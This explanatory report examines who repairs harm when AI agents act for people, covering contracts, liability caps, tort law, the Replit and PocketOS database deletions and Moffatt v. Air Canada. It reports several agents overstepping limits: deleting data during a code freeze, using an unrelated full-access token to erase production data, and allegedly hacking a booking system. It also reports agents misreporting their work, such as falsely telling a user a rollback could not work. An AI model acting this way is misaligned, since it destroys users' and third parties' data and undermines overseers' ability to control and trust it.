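# Who repairs the harm when an AI agent acts on someone's behalf

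## What repairing harm involves and who could do it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, acting on files, accounts, payments or other systems without a person approving each step. Companies and individuals use agents to write software, answer customers, buy goods and keep records. Sometimes an agent deletes, buys or sends something it should not have. Remediation is everything people do afterward to put the harm right. It includes restoration, which returns a thing to its state before the agent acted, and compensation, which gives the injured person money or another benefit for any loss that remains. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of how people challenge AI systems, makes the same distinction and gives reinstated benefits and corrected grades as examples of restoration.

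### One task and the parties behind it

An invented case shows who is involved. The owner of a five-person boiler servicing firm subscribes to an office assistant, an AI agent sold by a software company, and gives it one instruction, to tidy the customer records. For an hour the agent merges duplicates correctly. It then classes 400 customers without a recent visit as inactive, deletes their records, cancels their winter appointments and charges some of them a cancellation fee to their saved cards. It also emails a letting agency that the firm has closed one landlord's account over unpaid bills, although the landlord owed nothing.

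The boiler firm is the user, the person or company that gives the agent its task. The software company is the deployer, which puts the agent to work or offers it to customers. A deployer often rents the underlying AI model from another company, the developer. An infrastructure provider rents out the computers that hold the records and perhaps the backups. A payment company moved the cancellation fees, and an insurer may have insured one of these businesses against part of the damage.

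A tenant in one of the landlord's flats has no heating in January because nobody came to service the boiler. The tenant is a third party, meaning a person who was harmed by an agent but neither used it nor had a contract with those who ran it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of failures between people and agents, describes a similar case in which a person lost a place because of an agent's action but had no relationship with the agent, its user or the request.

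### Four separate jobs

Somebody first has to stop the agent. The owner can close the browser window, but that may not stop an agent running on the software company's servers. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* records agents that kept acting while people tried to stop them. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's review of supplier contracts, warns that a business may be unable to suspend or override an agent in real time if its contract doesn't explicitly give it the right to do so.

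Companies further up the chain can suspend a customer's access. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the developer's standard contract with businesses, allow it to do this when, for example, its own services are at risk or a customer breaks its rules. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business, reserves a similar power in its customer agreement and may also act when a customer's use endangers third parties. Neither clause requires the company to step in when a boiler firm's customer list is being deleted.

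Restoring the records is a separate task that requires a copy or log from before the agent acted. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, a blog post on agent failures, lists methods that database engineers already use, including a journal that logs every operation before it takes effect, old versions that nobody can overwrite, and read-only backups. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Google's Antigravity coding agent was clearing the cache of a single project when it ran a command that deleted the user's entire drive partition. The command bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed.

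The agent that caused the harm may be poorly suited to repair it. Vanlightly recounts a case with Gemini CLI, another Google agent. A command to create a folder failed, but the agent acted as if it had worked and moved the user's files one by one into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in a place that had never existed. Vanlightly would hesitate to let an agent in that state attempt a repair because it could do more damage, and suggests that people or separate systems may have to take over.

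Even a perfect backup would not undo everything in the boiler case. The cancelled appointments may have gone to other customers. The payment company can refund the cancellation fees, but a refund is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. Both the charge and the refund stay on the customer's statement.

Harm that nobody reverses causes financial losses. The firm's staff spend days telephoning customers, some customers go elsewhere, and the tenant buys electric heaters. Compensating people for these losses is the only part of the repair that requires no access to the systems. Any of the companies or an insurer could do it, so it depends only on whether one of them has the money and a duty to pay.

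Meanwhile the letting agency still believes that the landlord does not pay, and restoring the database does not change that. The agency and anyone it has told need a written correction from a sender they will believe. The boiler firm is best placed to send it, provided the firm knows that the agent sent the email. The person who needs a correction often cannot compel those who could make it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* cites the case of a public figure for whom ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth, which OpenAI refused to correct or delete. In such cases the person asking for the correction was often the subject of the output and had never typed the prompt.

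### Fault and the ability to repair

If the software company set up its agent to treat inactive records as rubbish, the company is at fault. But it cannot restore a database if the only backup is in an account it does not control. The infrastructure provider has the disks, though it did nothing wrong.

The AWS customer agreement makes the customer responsible for all activity in its account, authorised or not, unless AWS's own breach caused it. The customer must also make backups. AWS accepts no liability for the value of the customer's content, and it caps its total liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months. For a business that pays $200 a month, that is $2,400. If a third party such as the tenant sued AWS over the customer's use of the service, the customer would have to cover AWS's losses.

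The developer's terms are similar. Anthropic's customers must judge whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it first. Anthropic promises to defend them only against third-party claims about intellectual property. It excludes liability for lost data and caps its other liability at twelve months' fees. Both limits apply to negligence and strict product liability as far as the law permits.

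Loyal Agents (2026) compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four put the risk of relying on the product on the user, and a paid subscription made no material difference. Google capped its liability at $200 or twelve months' fees, whichever was greater, and xAI capped its liability at $100 or the fees paid. Loyal Agents points out that a deployer can promise its own customers more than the developer promised the deployer. But Clifford Chance finds that suppliers typically provide agent software "as is" and usually exclude liability for the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause, such as the loss of a database that a coding agent deletes.

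There is a case for this arrangement. A storage company cannot easily tell a mistaken deletion from a deliberate one, and the customer knows best what its records are worth and how many copies to keep. The argument is weaker for the boiler firm because it bought an office assistant, and the software company signed the storage contract.

Contracts also have limits. Clifford Chance notes that in some jurisdictions a company cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, or for violating certain data protection, employment and consumer rights. In the United States, 49 states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows customers to reverse some mistaken transactions made through an agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that this rule applies regardless of the provider's terms. A contract also binds only those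 who made it, so a liability cap does not bind the tenant, who never agreed to it.

Voluntary standards go further than most contracts, at least on paper. In 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published guidance on responsible AI that lists six steps for companies. The last is to provide for remediation, or cooperate in it, "when appropriate". The OECD also notes that other frameworks for managing AI risk cover remediation less fully.

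### Two conditions for redress

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, looked at what decides whether a remedy happens in an AI supply chain, the network of companies that contribute models, data and computing to one product. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- Recourse halts the harm, through an action by the responsible party or by the harmed one.
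- Repair corrects the harm, with the aim of returning the harmed party to its earlier state.
- Reparation compensates for the harm.
- Prevention reduces the harm before it occurs.

Recourse corresponds to stopping, repair to restoring, and reparation to paying. Prevention happens too early to count as remediation. The typology by Hopkins and colleagues has no separate category for correcting what others were told. This would presumably fall under repair, although it works differently. They describe how false content can spread to search results, other platforms and the training data of later models, where no single correction reaches every copy. They also leave out recognition of the harm because they regard it as a precondition of any redress. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) instead treats acknowledgment as a goal of reparation in its own right.

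Redress depends on two conditions. The first, which Hopkins and colleagues call consensus, is that the necessary parties agree to the remedy or are effectively compelled to accept it. The second, achievability, is that the remedy is physically, technically and legally possible for the parties involved. In the boiler case, if the provider has a backup but declines to search for it, the remedy is achievable but lacks consensus. A court order can substitute for the provider's consent, but if the backup is gone, neither an order nor a willing provider can restore it.

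A hypothetical hospital case shows how the two conditions interact. A speech-to-text company updates the model that transcribes doctors' dictation. The new version is better overall but makes more mistakes with a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The mistakes enter the patients' records. A second company's model reads those records to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its estimates become unreliable, so doctors respond too slowly to some high-risk patients.

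The hospital can stop the harm on its own by switching off the sepsis model. Repair is harder because the speech company may not know it has caused any harm, and the sepsis company may not know the speech company exists. Compensation has to wait until somebody traces the cause. A rival sepsis model could fail in the same way if it depends on the same transcriptions.

Market structure also affects whether harm gets repaired. Hopkins and colleagues argue that a single firm owning all the parts can fix the fault more easily but has little incentive to admit it or pay. With many independent suppliers, the hospital has more bargaining power and can switch, but it may never learn which supplier was responsible. Each company can plausibly blame the next, and injured people may go from one support desk to another without getting a remedy. The work is conceptual and based on an imagined case, with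 no interviews or outcome data, so it identifies what can block a remedy but doesn't measure how often that happens.

### The legal vocabulary

According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, AI has no legal personality under English law, so nobody can sue the agent, and a person or a company has to answer for the harm. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, started from this point in its draft on AI harms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a human agent owes loyalty and care to the person it acts for. Because an AI agent cannot owe these duties, the law has to place them elsewhere, for instance on the deployer.

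Contract is usually the starting point. A contract claim rests on a promise the other side broke, so the caps and exclusions above matter a great deal. HSF Kramer reports that the Taskforce, in its draft, treats the chain of contracts as the most important framework in many commercial situations and expects that cases that depend on negligence may be rare. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final statement of July 2026 largely kept to the draft's position that existing law governs most AI harms. The statement is a legal opinion, not legislation, so a court may disagree.

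Without a contract, an injured person has to rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs. The most important tort here is negligence, or carelessness. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, negligence requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm.

The harm must also have been foreseeable, which is harder to establish when an agent acts. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that a user who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write and send one. But an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, and the user cannot foresee them all. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that, under the Taskforce's statement, developers of general-purpose models will also not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain. This defence should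 weaken as the typical failures of agents become widely known.

*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that a user's liability depend on whether they controlled or knowingly approved the means the agent used. In its example, a user asks an agent to arrange contacts around the Davos meeting, and the agent negotiates and accepts a five-figure sponsorship payment. The user wanted the goal but never approved the means. A court would read the agent's log to see whether the interface gave the user a real chance to check the commitment before the agent made it. A user who had knowingly granted blanket authority to pay might bear a share of the fault. Under the proposed test, an instruction to tidy records would not by itself make the boiler firm liable for an invented debt.

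Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof that anybody was careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies it to producers of defective software, including AI systems. The claimant still has to find someone to claim from, and may be unable to. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone. The company running the service sees the traffic but cannot identify the account behind it.

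The kind of loss matters as much as the kind of claim. Negligence law covers personal injury, such as the tenant falling ill from the cold, and property damage, such as a frozen pipe bursting over the tenant's furniture. It covers pure economic loss much less often. Farnsworth's *The Economic Loss Rule* defines this as a financial loss unaccompanied by personal injury or property damage. People injured by an exploding toaster can sue the seller in tort, but the owner of a toaster that merely doesn't toast has to rely on contract. If a trucker carelessly destroys a bridge, a restaurant on the far side generally cannot recover for its lost business.

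Hecht (2014), writing for the Texas Supreme Court, explained that the rule sets a more definite limit on liability than foreseeability can. Farnsworth, who drafted the American Law Institute's restatement of this area of law, thinks many courts state the rule too broadly and objects to the idea that money losses are naturally less serious. Farnsworth sees two good reasons for the rule. People who make a deal can divide the risks themselves, and without the rule a careless act could bring unlimited claims. The boiler firm had a contract and could, in theory, have bargained, but the tenant could not, so the fear of unlimited claims is the only reason left to refuse compensation for the electric heaters.

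Lost data fits badly into these categories. American courts have tended not to treat data as property separate from the device that held it, so a firm that loses only records may have suffered a pure economic loss. A court that did count the records as the firm's property would help the firm but could hurt everyone who relies on it, since their lost income would then resemble that of the restaurant beyond the bridge. Such losses are already occurring. Lander & Rogers' *Agentic AI contracts* describes how an agent deleted the database of the software supplier PocketOS in April 2026, and the supplier's clients lost access.

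The tort of defamation covers false statements to others that harm a person's reputation. The landlord could sue for defamation over the email about unpaid bills. Damages would compensate the landlord for lost business, but someone would still need to tell the letting agency that the debt never existed.

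## Deleted company databases: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

When an AI agent deletes a company's database, the company has to find a surviving copy and someone able and willing to restore it. In July 2025, a customer of the software platform Replit found both within a day. In April 2026, the software company PocketOS waited about two days for its hosting provider to restore a copy the provider had kept all along.

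### Replit's rollback

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building a web app on Replit, a platform where people build and host software with the help of the company's AI agent. Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days when it deleted the app's database of executive contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He had declared a code freeze, an order to leave everything unchanged. Leo's Lightbulbs, a newsletter, reports that the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies and also generated about 4,000 fake user accounts.

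Lemkin made the deletion public on X on 18 July. Replit has a rollback function that returns a project to an earlier saved state, but Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told him it would not work in this case. The agent said every version of the database was gone. Lemkin tried the function anyway. In a post also dated 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that "the rollback did work".

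The agent's answer also seems to have contradicted Replit's description of rollbacks. The Stack quotes a passage, apparently from Replit's documentation, which lists database changes among those a rollback reverses. The passage also includes a warning that a rollback affects the entire development environment, so a user who restores yesterday's state to undo a deletion also loses today's good work.

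Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data, while Fast Company credits Replit. Both can be right, since Lemkin started the rollback and Replit had built the rollback feature and stored the earlier state. Neither mentions any records that stayed lost. But the recovery depended on Lemkin ignoring what the agent told him. A less experienced user might have believed it and begun collecting the contacts again by hand.

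On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and, according to NDTV, promised Lemkin a refund "for the trouble" and an investigation into the cause. Leo's Lightbulbs reports that Replit paid the refund. Masad also pointed out that users could restore a backup with one click. Replit began separating the databases that developers experiment on from the live production databases that businesses depend on. It also improved its rollback systems and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss.

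Lemkin had to deal with only one company, because Replit supplied the agent, the hosting and the database. Hopkins and colleagues expect such a company to find repair easier but to have little incentive to admit a fault. Replit admitted fault within two days, after Lemkin had described the whole episode in public.

### PocketOS and its customers

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS stored its data on servers rented from Railway, a hosting provider. PocketOS was the user, Cursor's maker was the deployer, Anthropic was the developer and Railway was the infrastructure provider.

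Crane published a detailed account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, while the data was still missing. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the software, when its login details failed to match. It looked for other credentials and found a token, a string of characters that works like a password, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent used it to send a single command, which took nine seconds to delete the volume (a virtual disk) that held the production database and its backups.

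| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April | The agent deletes the volume in the afternoon. Within ten minutes Crane alerts Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and another senior employee on X. |
| Saturday 25 April | Rental companies open without their recent bookings. PocketOS runs on a three-month-old backup. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still cannot tell Crane whether it can recover the rest. |
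| Sunday 26 April | Cooper gets in touch with Crane, and Railway restores the data within 30 minutes. |
| Tuesday 28 April | Railway publishes its own account and describes what it has changed. |

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the staff had no record of them. All reservations and new customer records from the previous three months were missing. Crane spent the day helping the rental companies reconstruct their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment histories. He wrote that every company was doing emergency work by hand.

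Customers who had joined PocketOS in the previous three months had no account in the database restored from the old backup, but Stripe went on billing them. Restoring one system to its January state does not help much when the systems connected to it contain data up to April, because somebody then has to reconcile them record by record. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

The rental companies at least had a contract with PocketOS, but the customers at the counter had none with PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic or Railway, and had probably never heard of them. Like the tenant without heating, these customers were third parties and could turn only to the rental company that had taken their booking.

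Cooper's first reply to Crane on Friday was that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Railway's early messages suggested that it could not recover the database or any backups. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) reported for ABC News that Crane and Cooper both say Railway restored the data on Sunday, within half an hour of Cooper contacting Crane. PocketOS lost the weekend because nobody with access to the surviving copy had used it sooner.

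That copy came from what Railway calls disaster backups. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway makes them for events such as hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, and keeps them at another site whether or not the customer has set up any backups. Railway says that PocketOS got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also describes the recovery as apparently complete. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, gives the three-month-old backup as the most recent surviving copy, but it was only the most recent one that Crane could reach himself.

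Some of the harm remained after Sunday. Nobody could restore the time the rental companies lost on Saturday, or any rentals that fell through at the counter. Bookings they had entered over the weekend also had to be merged with the recovered database.

There is no sign that anyone paid for the harm. Crane had contacted lawyers by Saturday, but he and Railway later described restored data and joint work on the platform, without mentioning a refund or compensation. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. To be compensated for the lost weekend, PocketOS's customers would have to claim against PocketOS, which would then have to recover the money from its own suppliers.

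### Backups within reach of the same token

A backup helps only if it survives whatever destroyed the original. Railway's ordinary volume backups are snapshots of a disk, which help when a faulty update corrupts some records. But the command that deleted PocketOS's disk also triggered the deletion of its snapshots, so one token was enough to remove both. Railway had documented this limitation by February 2026, writing that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane complained that the company had buried this fact while advertising the snapshots as protection.

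The disaster backups survived because no customer's token could reach them. For the same reason, Crane could not restore from them and did not know whether Railway had anything to restore. In Hopkins and colleagues' terms, the remedy was achievable from the start, but it also needed cooperation from Railway, which had not promised PocketOS this kind of recovery.

Other Railway customers fared worse. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer used the same command to remove a faulty volume but picked the wrong one (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The customer asked whether Railway had any copy. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread closed automatically after a period without activity. The reply did not mention disaster backups, perhaps because none existed for that volume or because nobody looked. Railway's public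 answer to this customer remained no, but two weeks later it fully recovered PocketOS's data.

In May a children's science education business asked Railway for the same help PocketOS had received, after someone ran a command that erased the contents of its database, including bookings and financial records. According to the accepted answer on the support forum, reported in docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole volume through Railway's systems, which the company guards against. The education business still had its volume but had erased the data inside it, and Railway does not reverse individual database commands. The customer accepted this explanation and began rebuilding the data from the database's own log of operations, but objected that Railway's article on PocketOS had made the company's protection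 sound broader than it is.

The distinction matters because an AI agent with access to a database can empty it as easily as it can delete the disk underneath. An older copy of the whole disk would presumably contain the erased tables too, so the refusal may have reflected the limits of Railway's service as much as any technical obstacle. In a September 2026 support thread, *Volume data loss*, Railway's automated support gave a similar answer to a customer with empty tables. It said that the company's databases are "unmanaged", meaning that customers look after them themselves, and that Railway had no automatic snapshots to restore.

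Railway has since changed the command that the agent used. When customers deleted a volume on Railway's website, they already had 48 hours to change their minds before it was erased. The API, which programs use to send commands, had no such delay. It now has the same 48-hour period, and Railway also delays the deletion of backups. An employee confirmed the change to another customer (sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*).

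With this delay, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion on Friday afternoon without anyone's help. But if an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the delay will have expired by the time staff notice on Monday morning. It also covers deleted volumes but not wiped ones, as a customer learned in May from the reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026).

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that customers had asked for restrictions for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project or one environment such as staging, but conceded that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious. Railway said it would look again at how it presents the choice. Both may have a point, because Crane wanted a token that could only manage domains, while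 Railway's project tokens limit where a program can act. A token that works on the live project could presumably still delete the live disk.

Railway's current guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, is more cautious than the company's article about PocketOS. It recommends using three kinds of protection together. Snapshots restore a whole disk to a fixed time. Continuous archiving can restore a database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks, if the customer switched it on beforehand. The third kind is a complete export, which the customer can store anywhere. The guide warns that only exports stored elsewhere survive if someone deletes the volume or the project. It doesn't tell customers to rely on the disaster backups that rescued PocketOS.

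The guide suggests sending exports to a separate storage area, either at Railway or with another company. After the PocketOS case, using another company looks safer, because a token with access to a whole Railway account might also reach a storage area at Railway. The guide also advises customers to practise restoring an export and to write down how long it took and how old the copy was. From these figures, a business can work out how long it would be closed and how much recent work it would lose.

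### What the contracts would pay

If Railway had found no copy and PocketOS had asked its suppliers for money, standard contracts in this industry would have left it little to claim. Terms vary by company, but a worked example with a liability cap of twelve months' fees, like those of Anthropic and AWS, shows the size of the gap between the loss and what a customer could recover.

A small company pays $200 a month for a coding agent. The agent deletes the company's database, and no copy survives. The company spends $50,000 on staff and consultants to rebuild the records, gives its customers $30,000 in credits, and loses $70,000 in cancelled subscriptions. The total loss is $150,000.

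| Situation | Most that the company can recover | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| It has subscribed for a full year | $2,400 | 1.6% |
| It subscribed three months ago | $600 | 0.4% |
| Three suppliers each charge $200 a month, and all are liable for a full year's fees | $7,200 | 4.8% |
| The contract excludes losses from deleted data altogether | $0 | 0% |

To recover anything up to the cap, the company still has to show that the supplier broke a promise or was careless. The last row may be the most realistic because Anthropic and AWS both exclude losses of this kind, so a claim for a deleted database could fail before anyone applies the cap.

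A company that uses a model through a coding agent usually has no contract with the model's developer, which is a further obstacle to a claim against the developer. The company pays the agent's maker, and the agent's maker pays the developer. If the agent's maker claims against the developer instead, the developer's own liability cap limits how much the maker can recover.

An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, can even make the customer worse off. If one of the company's own customers brought a $20,000 claim against AWS, the indemnity in AWS's customer agreement would require the company to cover it. That is more than eight times the $2,400 the company could recover from AWS.

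Other sources of compensation are also uncertain. Salangsang notes that cyber insurance policies are written for intrusions, so they may not pay when a company's own agent deletes records with valid credentials. The European Union's new product liability rules don't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes.

### The dispute over liability caps

Vendors can defend their caps by pointing out that a $150,000 loss equals a year's fees from more than 62 customers who pay $200 a month. Whether a vendor could afford full compensation depends on how often such losses happen. If one customer in 1,000 had such a loss each year, full compensation would cost $150 per customer per year, about 6% of the fees. If one in 100 did, it would cost $1,500, or more than 60% of the fees.

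Customers who pay the same $200 can also have very different amounts at stake. One may keep a hobby project on the service and another a hospital's records. Without a cap, the hobbyist's fees would help pay for the hospital's risk. Thousands of customers also use the same model, so a single fault could affect many of them at once. Salangsang cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who said that the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error.

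Finally, vendors argue that customers are in the best position to prevent the loss. Cooper told ABC that the PocketOS deletion was the work of a "rogue customer AI" that the customer had given full permissions. PocketOS had also kept no recent export outside Railway, although it could have read in the documentation what would happen to the snapshots.

Crane replies that he had followed the vendors' advice. PocketOS paid for one of the most capable models available and had written explicit safety rules for the agent. Cursor advertised safeguards against destructive commands. Railway did not warn on its website that a token for managing domains could delete a live database, and Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known. On this view, the vendor should bear the risks that only it could see, though a customer can reasonably bear the ones it knows about.

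The history of the delete command supports Crane on this point. Railway already had the 48-hour delay on its website and needed only days to add it to the API, so prevention evidently took little work. The company did not add the delay after antjanlaban's loss on 13 April, but did so after Crane's post, which ABC reports had more than 6.8 million views. Reputation protected the customer with a large audience, and vendors could cite this as evidence that it disciplines them without any liability. But a cap at a few months' or a year's fees gave Railway little financial reason to act on the quieter complaint.

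Crane demanded, among other things, that hosting companies publish recovery commitments, so that customers know in advance what a host will try to restore and how quickly. He did not ask for unlimited damages. A recovery commitment would avoid most of the vendors' objections to higher caps, because its cost does not grow with the value of the customer's data. Railway restored PocketOS's database in half an hour, and more valuable records would not have taken longer.

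## A customer misled by an airline chatbot: claims under existing law

Jer Crane of PocketOS contacted lawyers but got the company's data back within days. Jake Moffatt, an Air Canada passenger, had to bring a claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars because a chatbot on its website had given a wrong answer about refunds.

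### The chatbot's answer

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page on which Air Canada stated that it did not accept requests after the trip.

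Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether a passenger could apply for it afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38.

Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and was still emailing Air Canada in February, when Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered Moffatt only a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

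### How the tribunal reached its decision

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, noted that the airline never explained why. Rivers took the argument to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

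Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term "negligent misrepresentation", but Rivers treated the claim that way. This tort has five elements and covers careless statements that cause a loss to someone who relies on them.

| What the claimant must show | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. | Air Canada owed one because it was providing a service to a consumer. |
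| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page. |
| The defendant made the statement negligently. | Air Canada did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and did not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. |
| The claimant reasonably relied on the statement. | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. |
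| The reliance caused a loss. | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at the full fare. |

The finding of negligence was generous to Moffatt. Air Canada had given the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and the decision contains nothing about how the airline built or tested it. Rivers appears to have inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the weak explanation. In an email to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases.

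A higher court in Germany has since reached a similar result. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a consumer organisation's claim against two doctors whose website chatbot had falsely presented them as specialists in aesthetic medicine. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and issued an injunction prohibiting the false claims, though it allowed an appeal. DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots tell customers. But the German injunction did not compensate anyone.

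Air Canada might have had a better defence in its contract with Moffatt. It cited its tariff, which contains the contract's terms, but did not provide the relevant part, so Rivers rejected the defence as unproven. Rivers therefore did not decide whether an exclusion clause would have defeated the claim.

Damages for negligent misrepresentation put the claimant in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Air Canada provided no evidence of the bereavement fare, so Rivers concluded that any such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted $380 each way, plus taxes and charges, as the fare. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

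The damages calculation contains two $10 errors, both of which reduced Moffatt's award. The tickets cost $1,640.36 in total, not $1,630.36, and the reduced outbound fare was $464.23 with taxes and charges, not $474.23. Moffatt should have received $670.88 in damages.

### When an agent acts

Air Canada's chatbot only gave information. Moffatt believed its answer and bought the tickets. If the airline had used an AI agent, the agent might have bought the wrong tickets itself or cancelled another passenger's seat to make room.

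Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a similar case in Australia. A user asked an AI agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person. That person had not relied on any statement, so a claim like Moffatt's would fail. The gym may owe them a replacement class or a refund under their contract. A claim against anyone else would probably have to rest on negligence, and the loss would be purely economic.

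A user whose own agent buys the wrong ticket, by contrast, can claim under their contract with the deployer, subject to the contract's liability caps, or dispute the payment through their bank, which is often quicker than going to a tribunal.

Moffatt's route also worked because the loss was large enough to be worth pursuing and small enough for a small claims tribunal. If the lost place in the fitness class was worth $30, a $125 fee would be more than four times the loss. The $150,000 lost in the earlier example of a deleted database would be far too much for such a tribunal, so the company would need lawyers and an ordinary court.

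The procedure was simple. Rivers decided the case from written submissions and could accept evidence that a court might not admit, and an ordinary employee represented Air Canada. Even so, Moffatt waited almost 15 months between the refund request and the order. A dispute about an agent that used several companies' systems would need technical evidence from each company, and some may be in other countries. The tribunal can order a party to act as well as to pay, so in principle it could make a company correct a record, but only if someone has brought that company into the case.

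Moffatt's most important evidence was a screenshot, which showed the chatbot's mistake in writing, including the 90-day period. Someone who loses a booking to an agent sees only that it is gone. The deployer may have a log of the agent's steps, and the booking company may have a record of the commands it received. Rivers held Air Canada's failure to provide the fare against it because the airline was best placed to do so. A tribunal could treat a deployer that withholds its logs the same way, but it would be harder to blame a gym for failing to produce the deployer's records.

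Finally, Moffatt knew whom to claim against, because Air Canada had sold the tickets, run the website and put the chatbot on it. Even if another company had supplied the chatbot, Moffatt would not have needed to identify it. The person removed from the fitness class, however, could blame the user for the instruction, the deployer for the agent's design, the developer for the model's behaviour, or the booking company for its weak security.

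### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view of who is liable

English courts have yet to decide a case like Moffatt's. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final legal statement on how existing law would apply to harm from AI. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists several subjects that the statement leaves out, including data protection and the formation of contracts by AI. The statement therefore does not settle whether a purchase that an agent makes without permission binds its user.

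Whittaker, a lawyer in the expert group that supported the drafting, and A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarise the Taskforce's view of each party.

| Party | When it is likely to be liable |
|---|---|
| A careless user | When the harm was foreseeable. |
| An employer | When an employee uses AI negligently at work. Nobody is vicariously liable for the AI itself, because it is not a legal person. |
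| A hospital or employer with a duty it cannot delegate | When a faulty AI tool harms a patient or worker, even if the organisation took reasonable care. It can then seek a contribution from the tool's developer. |
| The maker of a specialised application | When it knew or should have known that errors were likely, hard to detect and harmful. |
| The developer of a general-purpose model | Rarely, when the harm comes from an unforeseeable or poorly tested use. |

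A&O Shearman sees a "squeezed middle" of application makers and deployers, who are more exposed to negligence claims than model developers but may be unable to pass the cost up the supply chain. The easiest company for an injured person to hold liable may therefore be a small one with little money.

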